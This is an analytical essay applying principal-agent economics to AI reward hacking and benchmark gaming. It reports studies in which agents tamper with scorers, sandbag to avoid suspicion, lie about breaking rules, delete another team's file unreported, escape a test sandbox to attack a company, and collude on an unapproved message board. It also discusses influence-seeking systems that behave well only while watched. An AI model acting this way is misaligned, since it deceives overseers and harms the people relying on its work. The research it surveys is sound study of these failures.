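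Raising the stakes has less predictable effects than Campbell's phrase "the more" implies. Higher stakes increased cheating in Chicago's weaker classrooms, but the eight-minute target achieved little in the parts of Britain where not much depended on it. Larger rewards increase both useful effort and gaming, and which grows faster depends on how hard each is. Koning and Heinrich (2013) report some evidence that results-based contracts raise measured performance, often with distortions, and that some governments have returned to fixed payments.

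These conditions come from comparing studies in different countries and trades, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. They can also change. New Zealand introduced its own six-hour emergency department target in 2009. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) tries to explain why gaming differed between hospitals and from one year to the next. An unconditional law gives no reason to expect those differences.

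Agents also learn how to game metrics over time. Courty and Marschke describe a cycle in American job training in which officials chose a metric, local managers found ways to game it, and officials found out and changed it. When the government began checking on trainees three months after they left, some centres appear to have responded with help, such as travel allowances, that kept people in their jobs until the day of the check. This helped the trainees, but it used money that might have paid for more training.

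## Do these models apply to AI agents?

Managers of job-training centres needed time to find ways to game each new metric. A company that trains an AI system on a metric deliberately runs the same kind of search, reinforcing whatever scores well over a very large number of attempts. But economists built their models of gaming for people who want money, dislike effort and can resign, and none of this is necessarily true of an AI agent.

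Some writers think the models apply anyway. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses principal-agent economics and agency law to analyse AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and conflicting goals arise whenever a person delegates to an AI agent, or one AI agent delegates to another. That seems right as a general description of the problem, but particular results, such as the fixed wage for the homeowner's builder, depend on assumptions that may not hold for software.

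### Wages, effort, risk, goodwill and quitting

An AI agent usually earns no wage. During training, an evaluator gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The weight the evaluator puts on each feature of an attempt corresponds to a bonus rate, but salary has no counterpart because nobody needs to persuade the system to take the work.

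A bonus changes a contractor's choices but not the contractor's tastes, so if the software company in the earlier example cancels its bonus, maintenance goes back to 4 units. A reward used in training changes the AI agent itself, and the resulting habits will remain after the company stops rewarding features, until further training removes them.

Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, doubt it matters much that AI agents aren't paid a wage, since an economist could replace the wage with something else the AI cares about, such as computing power. That works only if the AI wants more computing power. A reader of their essay suggested a closer analogy, in which the AI's own motivation is the contract and nobody has to enforce it. But developers can't install a motivation directly. They shape it largely through scores, and a badly chosen score can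 become part of the agent's motivation.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes an arrangement similar to employment for AI assistants that keep their memory and accounts for months. The principal would allocate computing budget and permissions to them according to verified results. In 240 runs with two language models, incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that allocated computing resources task by task raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. However, better resources can improve an agent's performance without making it more motivated.

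Effort can be diverted even when work isn't tiring. An AI agent with a fixed computing budget can't use the same minute for both features and maintenance, so the tasks compete even if neither is a burden, much as they did for the builder with limited attention. The company can enlarge the budget. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) studies a model in which the prompt acts as a reward function and the principal also sets the computing budget. In that model, a larger budget increases output but does not widen the range of mixtures the principal can obtain. If training on one skill improves another, the tasks are complements, and rewarding one can improve performance on both.

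Risk aversion mostly doesn't apply to AI agents. A training procedure that maximises average reward is risk-neutral, and so is the agent in Su's model. This sets r to zero in the earlier formulas, so a faithful measure is better than a distorted one, no matter how noisy it is. However, training needs more examples to learn from a noisier reward, and the faithful measure may still not be available for five years.

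Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage worked because the contractor would do some maintenance without being paid for it. The nearest equivalent is an AI agent that writes tidy code because its earlier training taught it to follow instructions and imitate good programmers. A company could rely on that training and not reward features at all. As with the contractor, whether it should depends on how much unrewarded good work it would otherwise lose. More is at stake with the agent, though, because rewarding features may weaken its tendency to do that work.

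A contractor who dislikes the terms can leave, so an employer has to offer at least what the contractor could earn elsewhere. An AI system generally can't leave, and its developer can copy, alter or delete it. The principal therefore has one less limit on how hard it can push a metric. It also loses a source of warning, since an employer learns something about a foolish target when people resign over it.

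### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI. Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluation without doing what the evaluators meant to check. They argue that it follows from five axioms, whatever method the developer uses to train the system:

- Quality has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
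- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has finite resources.
- Each tool the agent can use adds a dimension of quality, and so do some pairs of tools, because the agent has to combine them properly.

Write wᵢ for the true value of dimension i and rᵢ for the weight it gets in the evaluation. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort as if dimension i had the effective weight

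λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it

(1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not

The "alignment gap" λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the score drives the agent's behaviour instead of the principal's real aims. When λ is 0, the agent does what the principal wants whether or not anyone is measuring. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. They claim only that the agent behaves as if it computed these weights, not that it does compute them.

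Proposition 1 states that such an agent puts less effort into every uncovered dimension than the principal would choose, and that the principal ends up worse off than necessary. It assumes that extra effort has diminishing returns and that every dimension gets some effort. This follows because the agent weights each uncovered dimension at 1 − λ times its true value and each covered dimension at a larger multiple. The budget is fixed, so effort moves towards the covered dimensions.

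This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's effort diversion, as Wang and Huang acknowledge. What they add is the hope of predicting it. A worker's private costs are hard to observe, but many developers use a reward model, a neural network that scores outputs, and they can calculate how its score responds to each dimension. The distortion index is the effective weight divided by the true one:

Dᵢ = effective weight / wᵢ

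Suppose accuracy and pleasing the user are each worth 1, the reward model gives them weights of 0.5 and 2, and λ is ½. Their indices are 0.75 and 1.5, so the system would flatter users at the expense of accuracy, even though the evaluation covers both.

The index is good for ranking dimensions of equal value but less good for judging whether a particular one gets too much effort. That depends more on how its index compares with the others than on whether it exceeds 1. A covered dimension with an index below 1 can get too much effort, although Wang and Huang say it gets too little. Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable and output on each is the square root of effort. If λ is ½ and the evaluation covers only one dimension, with a weight of 0.8, that dimension's index is 0.9 and the other's is 0.5. The agent then puts 76 percent of its effort into the covered dimension, when half would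 be best.

### Does more missing mean more harm?

The most alarming claim concerns tools. With T tools, Wang and Huang put the number of quality dimensions at no fewer than

T + αT(T − 1)/2

where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. If every pair does, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. A company that can afford two checks per tool covers 36 percent of the 55 and only 4 percent of the 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, coverage falls towards zero. From this, Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit.

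The axioms imply that coverage falls, but not that harm grows as a result. Proposition 1 compares an agent with the ideal, and it doesn't show that the loss rises as coverage falls. If an evaluation covers nothing, every effective weight is (1 − λ)wᵢ, so the proportions are right and there is no distortion, because the agent has no score to game.

In the square-root example, suppose every dimension is worth 1 and the evaluation covers only one of them. The table shows the share of attainable value that the principal loses.

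| Dimensions | λ = ½, reward weight 1 | λ = 0.9, reward weight 1 | λ = ½, reward weight equal to the number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1% | 22.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 31.4% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 42.5% | 44.5% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 22.7% | 80.3% |

With λ at ½ and a reward weight of 1, the loss rises slightly from two dimensions to three, then falls almost to zero as more are added. Each uncovered dimension keeps an effective weight of ½, so with 100 dimensions, the 99 uncovered ones together outweigh the one that the evaluation covers. In general, the loss in this setting is greatest when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions. The company with two checks per tool would lose 5.7 percent with 10 tools and 1.7 percent with 100.

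The last column assumes instead that the score's influence grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, as it might if a developer trained harder on the same score while the job became more complicated. The loss then rises to 80 percent. A system driven by the score alone (λ = 1, which the axioms exclude) would lose 90 percent with 100 dimensions, because all its effort would go into one of them. So Wang and Huang may be right about tools, but only with a further assumption about how strongly the score influences the system compared with everything else it has learned to do.

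The number of signals is also a poor measure of an evaluation's quality. A single score would distort nothing if it were the true total, the sum of each quality times its real value, because every rᵢ would then equal wᵢ and every effective weight would be correct. Ten separate scores that all ignored maintenance would do far worse. Wang and Huang consider the objection that one evaluator could judge a whole piece of work, and they answer that a single score covers only one dimension however sophisticated the evaluator is. That one dimension could be the true total, but nobody knows how to build such a score, which is again the problem of the angle between metric and goal.

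Wang and Huang offer two further conjectures. The first is that, beyond some level of capability, an agent would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate, because it would gain more from that than from doing the work better. They name the situations below and above this level after Goodhart and Campbell, respectively. The second is that the principal could then be worse off with a more capable agent until evaluation improved to match. The argument assumes that the coverage of evaluation stays the same, or perhaps shrinks, as agents become more capable, and Wang and Huang say that their proof is incomplete. The worry is plausible because capable agents produce longer and more complicated work, but they can also help to check it.

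### Selection without intent

An AI system need not care about its score for gaming to spread. The developer only has to keep the versions that score best.

Suppose each version's score is the sum of its real quality and its gaming, which vary independently and are normally distributed with equal spread. If the developer keeps the top 10 percent by score, those versions will average 1.24 standard deviations above the mean of all versions in both quality and gaming. Selection therefore raises gaming as much as quality, even though the developer doesn't want gaming and no version has tried to deceive anyone.

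If the standard deviation of gaming is twice that of quality, the same selection raises quality by only 0.79 and gaming by 3.14 on the same scale. The gains are proportional to the variances, so gaming rises four times as much as quality. Selecting on a metric that allows many ways to cheat will therefore mostly increase cheating, even if quality also varies a good deal.

Selection can still be worth doing, because the developer ends up with better systems if the gaming is harmless padding. With equal spreads, the developer loses overall only if a unit of gaming does more damage than a unit of quality does good. With the wider spread, the developer loses overall if a unit of gaming does more than a quarter of that damage.

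This is close to the regressional form of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, in which top scorers are partly lucky. But a habit of gaming, unlike luck, carries over to the next job.

Delay makes this worse. If a developer updates a system every quarter and the outcome that matters takes five years to appear, 20 rounds of selection will have passed before the first version's results come in. The score may rise each time. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which systems improve themselves. Some already rewrite the software that controls their tools and keep the changes that raise a benchmark score. But the developer wants a system that is better at building its own successor, and Akhbari notes that this shows only over a long horizon.

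### Getting what we measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) applies the same reasoning to a whole society. A campaign can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping whatever works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is harder to do this way, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Trial and error suits goals that people can measure soon, and machine learning makes it far more powerful, so machine learning should widen the gap between achieving what people can measure and achieving what they care about.

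One of Christiano's examples, which would have been familiar to Campbell, is the difference between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. He expects people to notice such failures at first and fix the metrics. But as the economy grows more complex, he expects these fixes to become too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people will have to rely on AI systems that pursue measurable goals of their own. People may be getting richer for much of this time, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

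AI research may contain this imbalance too. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that developers can ultimately check whether AI has become more capable against measures such as revenue, but have only fallible human judgement to check whether it is doing what people intend. Automating research might therefore speed up progress on capabilities much more than progress on making AI do what people intend.

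The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the literature on principals and agents gives no reason to expect a catastrophe. Economists have found that hidden actions, noisy results and many other things make delegation harder, but they have not found that greater intelligence in the agent does. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, who still extract only modest gains. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch, who would not obviously be better off with stupid advisers.

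Carlier and Davidson give the best answer to whether these models apply to AI agents. The usual model assumes that the principal knows every action the agent could take but can't see which one it took. The agent may be perfectly rational, but it can't surprise the principal by inventing a new action. Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and found two. The literature is therefore weak evidence that a much cleverer agent is safe, and no evidence that one is dangerous. Hanson considers this a generic complaint, since no theory has explored every combination of assumptions.

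Stuart Armstrong objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that young monarchs' advisers may depose them, a problem economists rarely model. Standard theory assumes that somebody enforces the contract. A reader pointed out that the useful comparison would be how often child and adult rulers lost their thrones, but nobody in the exchange had the figures.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a different argument to reach a conclusion that differs from Hanson's. They study an agent that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, nearly any such objective leads to disaster if the agent is capable enough, while limiting its capability by the right amount produces good results. For example, an untrained robot will fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe, while an extremely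 capable robot with a badly specified objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it. The proof assumes that the objective stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a principal who revises the metric every year. In that case, the disagreement again depends on whether Christiano is right that people will eventually lose the ability to revise metrics well.

That claim is the weakest part of his argument. Carlier and Davidson report Ben Garfinkel's observation that people have relied on more proxies and optimized them harder since the industrial revolution, while life has mostly improved. It is also odd to suppose that AI could run a police force well enough to deceive a whole country but couldn't follow a vague instruction to prevent crime. In the discussion under the essay, Carl Shulman argued that a halfway state would not last, because people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to undo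 the manipulation and build better AI, while people without it would lose control altogether. Christiano himself thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe.

He also told Carlier and Davidson that his argument doesn't require AI agents to extract unusually large gains from their principals. Ordinary gains, accumulated over time, could leave people richer but with a smaller share of influence over the future. This argument is more modest than Hanson's reading of it and harder to refute with evidence that living standards have risen.

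### Who has career concerns?

Developers of AI systems clearly have career concerns. Their sales and funding depend on the opinions of customers and investors, who see benchmark scores long before they know how useful a system will be over several years.

The result is signal jamming of the kind Holmström described. If customers believe that every developer gains 5 points by training its systems on questions resembling the benchmark, they will subtract 5 from every published score. A developer that doesn't train this way and scores 70 will be judged as if it had scored 65. Each new system also differs in ability from the last, so customers never finish learning how capable a developer's systems are, and the incentive to inflate scores doesn't fade.

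It is less clear whether the AI system has career concerns of its own. A developer may keep or replace it according to its score, but this gives the system an incentive only if its behaviour depends on what will happen to it. Su's long-lived assistants are meant to meet this condition. The developer gives them a record, a memory and a future budget to lose, and Su treats the continuity of their identity as the weight they place on the future, without claiming anything about whether the assistants have feelings.

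In Su's model, an assistant works hard only if that weight, δ, is high enough. Suppose the assistant earns 1 for each verified success, and the principal checks half of all tasks. Hard work succeeds 90 percent of the time and costs the assistant 0.3, while slack work succeeds half the time and costs nothing. Su's formula gives a threshold of 0.4, but it treats a slack assistant as certain to lose its bonuses and a diligent one as certain to keep them. The contract Su describes ends the bonuses whenever a check finds a failure, and diligent assistants sometimes fail too. Accounting for this raises the threshold to 0.8, so continuity has to be much stronger than the formula suggests.

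Christiano's essay describes a more worrying kind of career concern, in which training might produce a system that seeks influence for its own sake. Such a system would score well in training as a way to gain influence, so selecting by score would not separate it from a system that simply does its job. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that enough training on outcomes far in the future would select for such systems, since acquiring resources and power helps with almost any distant goal. If so, rewarding later outcomes, the apparent fix for a bad interim metric, could itself produce influence-seeking systems.

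In Holmström's model, managers stop making an effort in the last year of their careers. Christiano expects something similar of influence-seeking AI systems, which would behave well while they needed human approval and stop once they no longer needed it. Their good behavior up to that point would be real, but it would be weak evidence of how they would behave afterward.

A system that answers one request and remembers nothing afterwards may have no career concerns. It can still game a metric, because its developer selected versions that did. An observer can't distinguish this system from one that is protecting its position by looking only at their scores. An experimenter could tell both systems that nobody will use the result. The system that games out of habit should keep doing so, while the one that stands to gain from a good score should change its behaviour if it believes the experimenter.

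## What have AI agents done when judged on intermediate benchmarks?

Developers, customers and investors judge AI agents largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can score quickly. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where automated tests show at once whether a change to a program works. It may take years to find out whether the change leaves the program easy to understand and extend.

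An agent's code can pass its tests and still be poor because the tests check too little or because the agent can't write anything better. It can also happen because the developer trained the agent so hard on test results that it neglects everything else, which is called effort diversion. To detect diversion, researchers have to change how much the score matters to the agent and see what happens to the rest of its work, which most benchmark studies don't do.

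### Would a reviewer accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard test of AI programmers, consists of 500 problems from the public records of open-source software projects. The agent gets a description of the problem and the project's code from that time, and writes a code change, called a patch. It never sees the tests that decide whether the patch passes.

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, examined whether the maintainers of those projects would accept the patches. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests, and METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether the tests reject good work. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

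METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers would have merged only 68 percent of them, which shows how much luck there is in a review, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. The average model passed the tests on a little under 60 percent of the problems. Maintainers would have merged its patch on a little over 20 percent, or roughly a third after the adjustment. The average gap between test scores and acceptance rates was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it.

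METR does not conclude that the agents could not do acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises, and better instructions might have fixed many complaints about style. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR made the agents' patches easier to accept by deleting leftover debugging files and telling the reviewers to ignore missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the measured gap may be out of date.

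The study shows that the score overstated how useful the patches were, but it can't show that training on tests made the code worse. Comparisons between models give mixed evidence on this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly solving the problem. That could be diversion, or there could simply have been more passing patches to find fault with. Between Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure, so whatever Anthropic did to raise the score did not reduce quality in that case.

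GPT-5 had 61 passing patches in the sample and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. A company that compared only their test scores would have missed the difference in quality.

Test scores also rose faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release. In November 2026, METR reported that AI agents were improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on tasks with checkable answers. That same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a growing gap between the two kinds of task. Both can be right, since the gap can grow when agents improve on both kinds but faster on one. A widening gap is evidence of diversion only if performance on the hard-to-score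 work is worse than it would have been with less training on scores.

Newer agents still had trouble with hard-to-score tasks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, describes agents that made critical errors on these tasks, did easier versions instead and overstated what they had achieved.

### When the tests are wrong

Unlike METR, which found tests that were too lenient, OpenAI found many that were too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description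 didn't include that name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

METR had assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and it found only one exception among the 27 problems it checked. OpenAI, by contrast, chose problems that models often failed. If strict tests also rejected many good patches in METR's sample, the true gap would be somewhat smaller than 24 points.

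The flaws matter more as scores rise. OpenAI's percentage amounts to 82 flawed problems out of 500, so an agent using only the problem descriptions could hardly score above 84 percent. The best published score had reached 80.9 percent. Near that limit, further gains increasingly have to come from guessing or remembering the hidden requirements.

OpenAI found that models remembered some of the benchmark's problems. It had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that it associated with a later version of the software, and the hidden tests required that parameter.

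This resembles the contractors in Texarkana who taught children the answers to the final test, but it can happen without anyone intending it, because the problems and their solutions are public and developers train models on public code. According to OpenAI, the benchmark was a strong signal of progress at first but became a poor one as scores approached the limit. This fits the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. It isn't effort diversion, because memorizing an answer doesn't necessarily make a model write worse code elsewhere.

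OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Human reviewers put the share at 34.1 percent, including 9.4 percent of all tasks whose main fault was that the tests checked too little. By their count, a system that passed every sound task and every task with lenient tests would score about 75 percent, so the leading system must also have passed at least about 36 tasks with strict, underspecified or misleading requirements. Some of those passes may have been sensible guesses at a project's conventions, and OpenAI found much less sign of memorised answers than in the older benchmark.

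### Choosing which score to publish

Developers can also raise their published scores without training on a test, by trying several versions of a system and reporting the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models.

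If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, purely by luck. Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer partly selects for quality. But a developer that tests one version and publishes the result will look worse than an equally good developer that tests 27 and publishes only the highest score.

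Much of this is what Courty and Marschke call relabelling. Customers could subtract the 20 points if they knew how many versions the developer had tried, but they usually don't.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a security company, tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports more of the results:

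| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table could be due to chance, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But chance can't explain the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent. Cheating rates therefore vary between AI agents, even those from the same company, with Google's models ranging from 8.0 to 62.8 percent.

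Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include both tampering with a scoring program and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent did free the space, so it didn't falsify its result, but it sacrificed something valuable that its instructions didn't measure.

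The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often agents broke the rules or went beyond the permitted scope in tests of hacking ability. AISI treats its counts as lower limits because the automated monitor that checked each run may miss some cases. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates of 7.8 to 14.1 percent for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with 67 attempts in 475 runs. Some agents searched the internet for published solutions, and others attacked systems that were not their target or looked for leaks in the evaluation software. The models did not always answer truthfully when researchers asked whether they had broken the rules.

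In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alarm. Agents may therefore cheat because they can't do the task honestly, so cheating and limited ability are not always competing explanations. This could also explain the high rate of cheating that URIBurner gives for tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, which is at least 16 percent of successful runs. If an agent appeared to succeed on half of such tasks, its honest success rate would be at most 42 percent.

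OpenAI's models had the highest rates of cheating in AISI's tests in July 2026 and some of the lowest in Gray Swan's tests that autumn. The models and tasks were different, so this doesn't show that OpenAI solved the problem. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, or hide their cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct answers, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

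*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes exploits easier to count than relying on human inspectors or AI judges, who can both be unreliable, although agents may also find loopholes that nobody planted.

Agents have also cheated in groups. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated test system and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

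There is less evidence from ordinary use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. These collections show that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody knows how many jobs the same agents completed without incident.

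### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

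Seeing another agent cheat had a much larger effect. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too. In some experiments, Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, from accepted to rejected, and most agents still copied it. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated.

Cheating carried over when Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

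These experiments show that exposure to cheating causes agents to cheat, but not that a stronger incentive does. Fund managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model copy each other to protect their reputations, while Vaid's agents copied cheats they knew had failed. Catching a cheat may therefore do little to prevent the next one if the principal leaves it in the shared record.

### How training selects habits

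Researchers have begun to measure how selection by score works inside a training run. In a common method of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much a habit grows with each batch of tasks:

growth = constant × π × Ā

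Here π is the share of attempts that show the habit, and Ā, the habit's advantage, is how far those attempts score above the average. A common habit with a small advantage can therefore spread faster than a rare one with a large advantage. For example, a habit that appears in 1 percent of attempts with an advantage of 2 grows by 0.02 times the constant, while one that appears in 20 percent with an advantage of 0.5 grows by 0.10 times the constant.

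A habit can also spread without contributing to the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a simple simulation with a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common in training when it tended to occur alongside high-quality actions, and rarer when it tended to occur alongside low-quality ones. Training couldn't produce the trait if no action had it to begin with. A flattering tone or a habit of skipping documentation could spread in the same way.

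Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers now rely mostly on verbal arguments about what causes a bad habit. The method is meant to let them remove the cause.

Training could favour the habit of working out what the grader, the program that scores the AI's attempts, will reward. This habit can help on every kind of task, while a trick for one kind of task helps only on that kind. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training therefore makes such reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking can prevail over other habits even if it is very rare at first, as long as the tasks are varied enough.

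### Does training teach agents to please the grader?

A model that does what its developer wants can get the same scores as one that does what its grader rewards, so Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader.

They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then did coding work in which it could finish the task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

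| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs was 16 points early in training and 78 points late. The later version could evidently keep its promise, since it usually did when it thought honesty would score well, so limited ability can't explain this result. This is much closer to a direct test of effort diversion than the benchmark studies are, because the researchers changed only which behavior the agent expected to score well, and the agent was less honest when it didn't expect honesty to score well.

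A later version might simply absorb the invented documents better. To check this, the team also ran experiments with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set various authorities against each other. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the grader wasn't one of the two authorities, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. The method also correctly identified the authority that the team had trained some models to please.

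The results are limited because the o3 versions had not had safety training, so they were not the model that customers used, and all the experiments involved coding. The documents may also have drawn the models' attention to honesty in general. The late version broke its promise almost as often before reading any documents as it did after they led it to believe that honesty scored poorly, so the belief that honesty scored well changed its behaviour more.

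In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after the same type of training, but did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the original finding, since Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied, but it does mean that training on automatically checked answers doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

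Training directly on cheating had a larger effect. Højmark and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests. Changing the models' beliefs about the grader shifted the original's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. The cheating version would have the larger alignment gap, λ, by Wang and Huang's measure.

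Training on a better score can also remove habits that agents learned from a bad one. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the formula predicted which habits would grow and accurately predicted how much misbehaviour would fall after the developers changed the reward.

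## What can a principal do when the outcome comes late or never?

Remedies for gaming differ most in how much they depend on someone seeing the final outcome. A company that will learn in five years how well a contractor maintained its software can hold back part of the pay until then, but a school that will never learn how curious its pupils became can't do the same. This table ranks the remedies from those that depend completely on seeing the outcome to those that don't need it.

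| Remedy | Does anyone have to see the final outcome? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Defer pay or reclaim it | Yes, for each agent | An agent who cares about later rewards |
| Wait before the next step | Yes, before the wait ends | Time |
| Pay on a forecast | In some cases, to check the forecasters | An outcome that someone could measure |
| Hide the weights or the test | No | A measure of every important task |
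| Judge the work or approve each step | No | A judge who can recognise good work |
| Weaken the bonus, split jobs or restrict tasks | No | Some willingness to do unrewarded work |
| Instil the purpose | No, but success is hard to check without it | Training that carries over to new situations |

### Deferring pay

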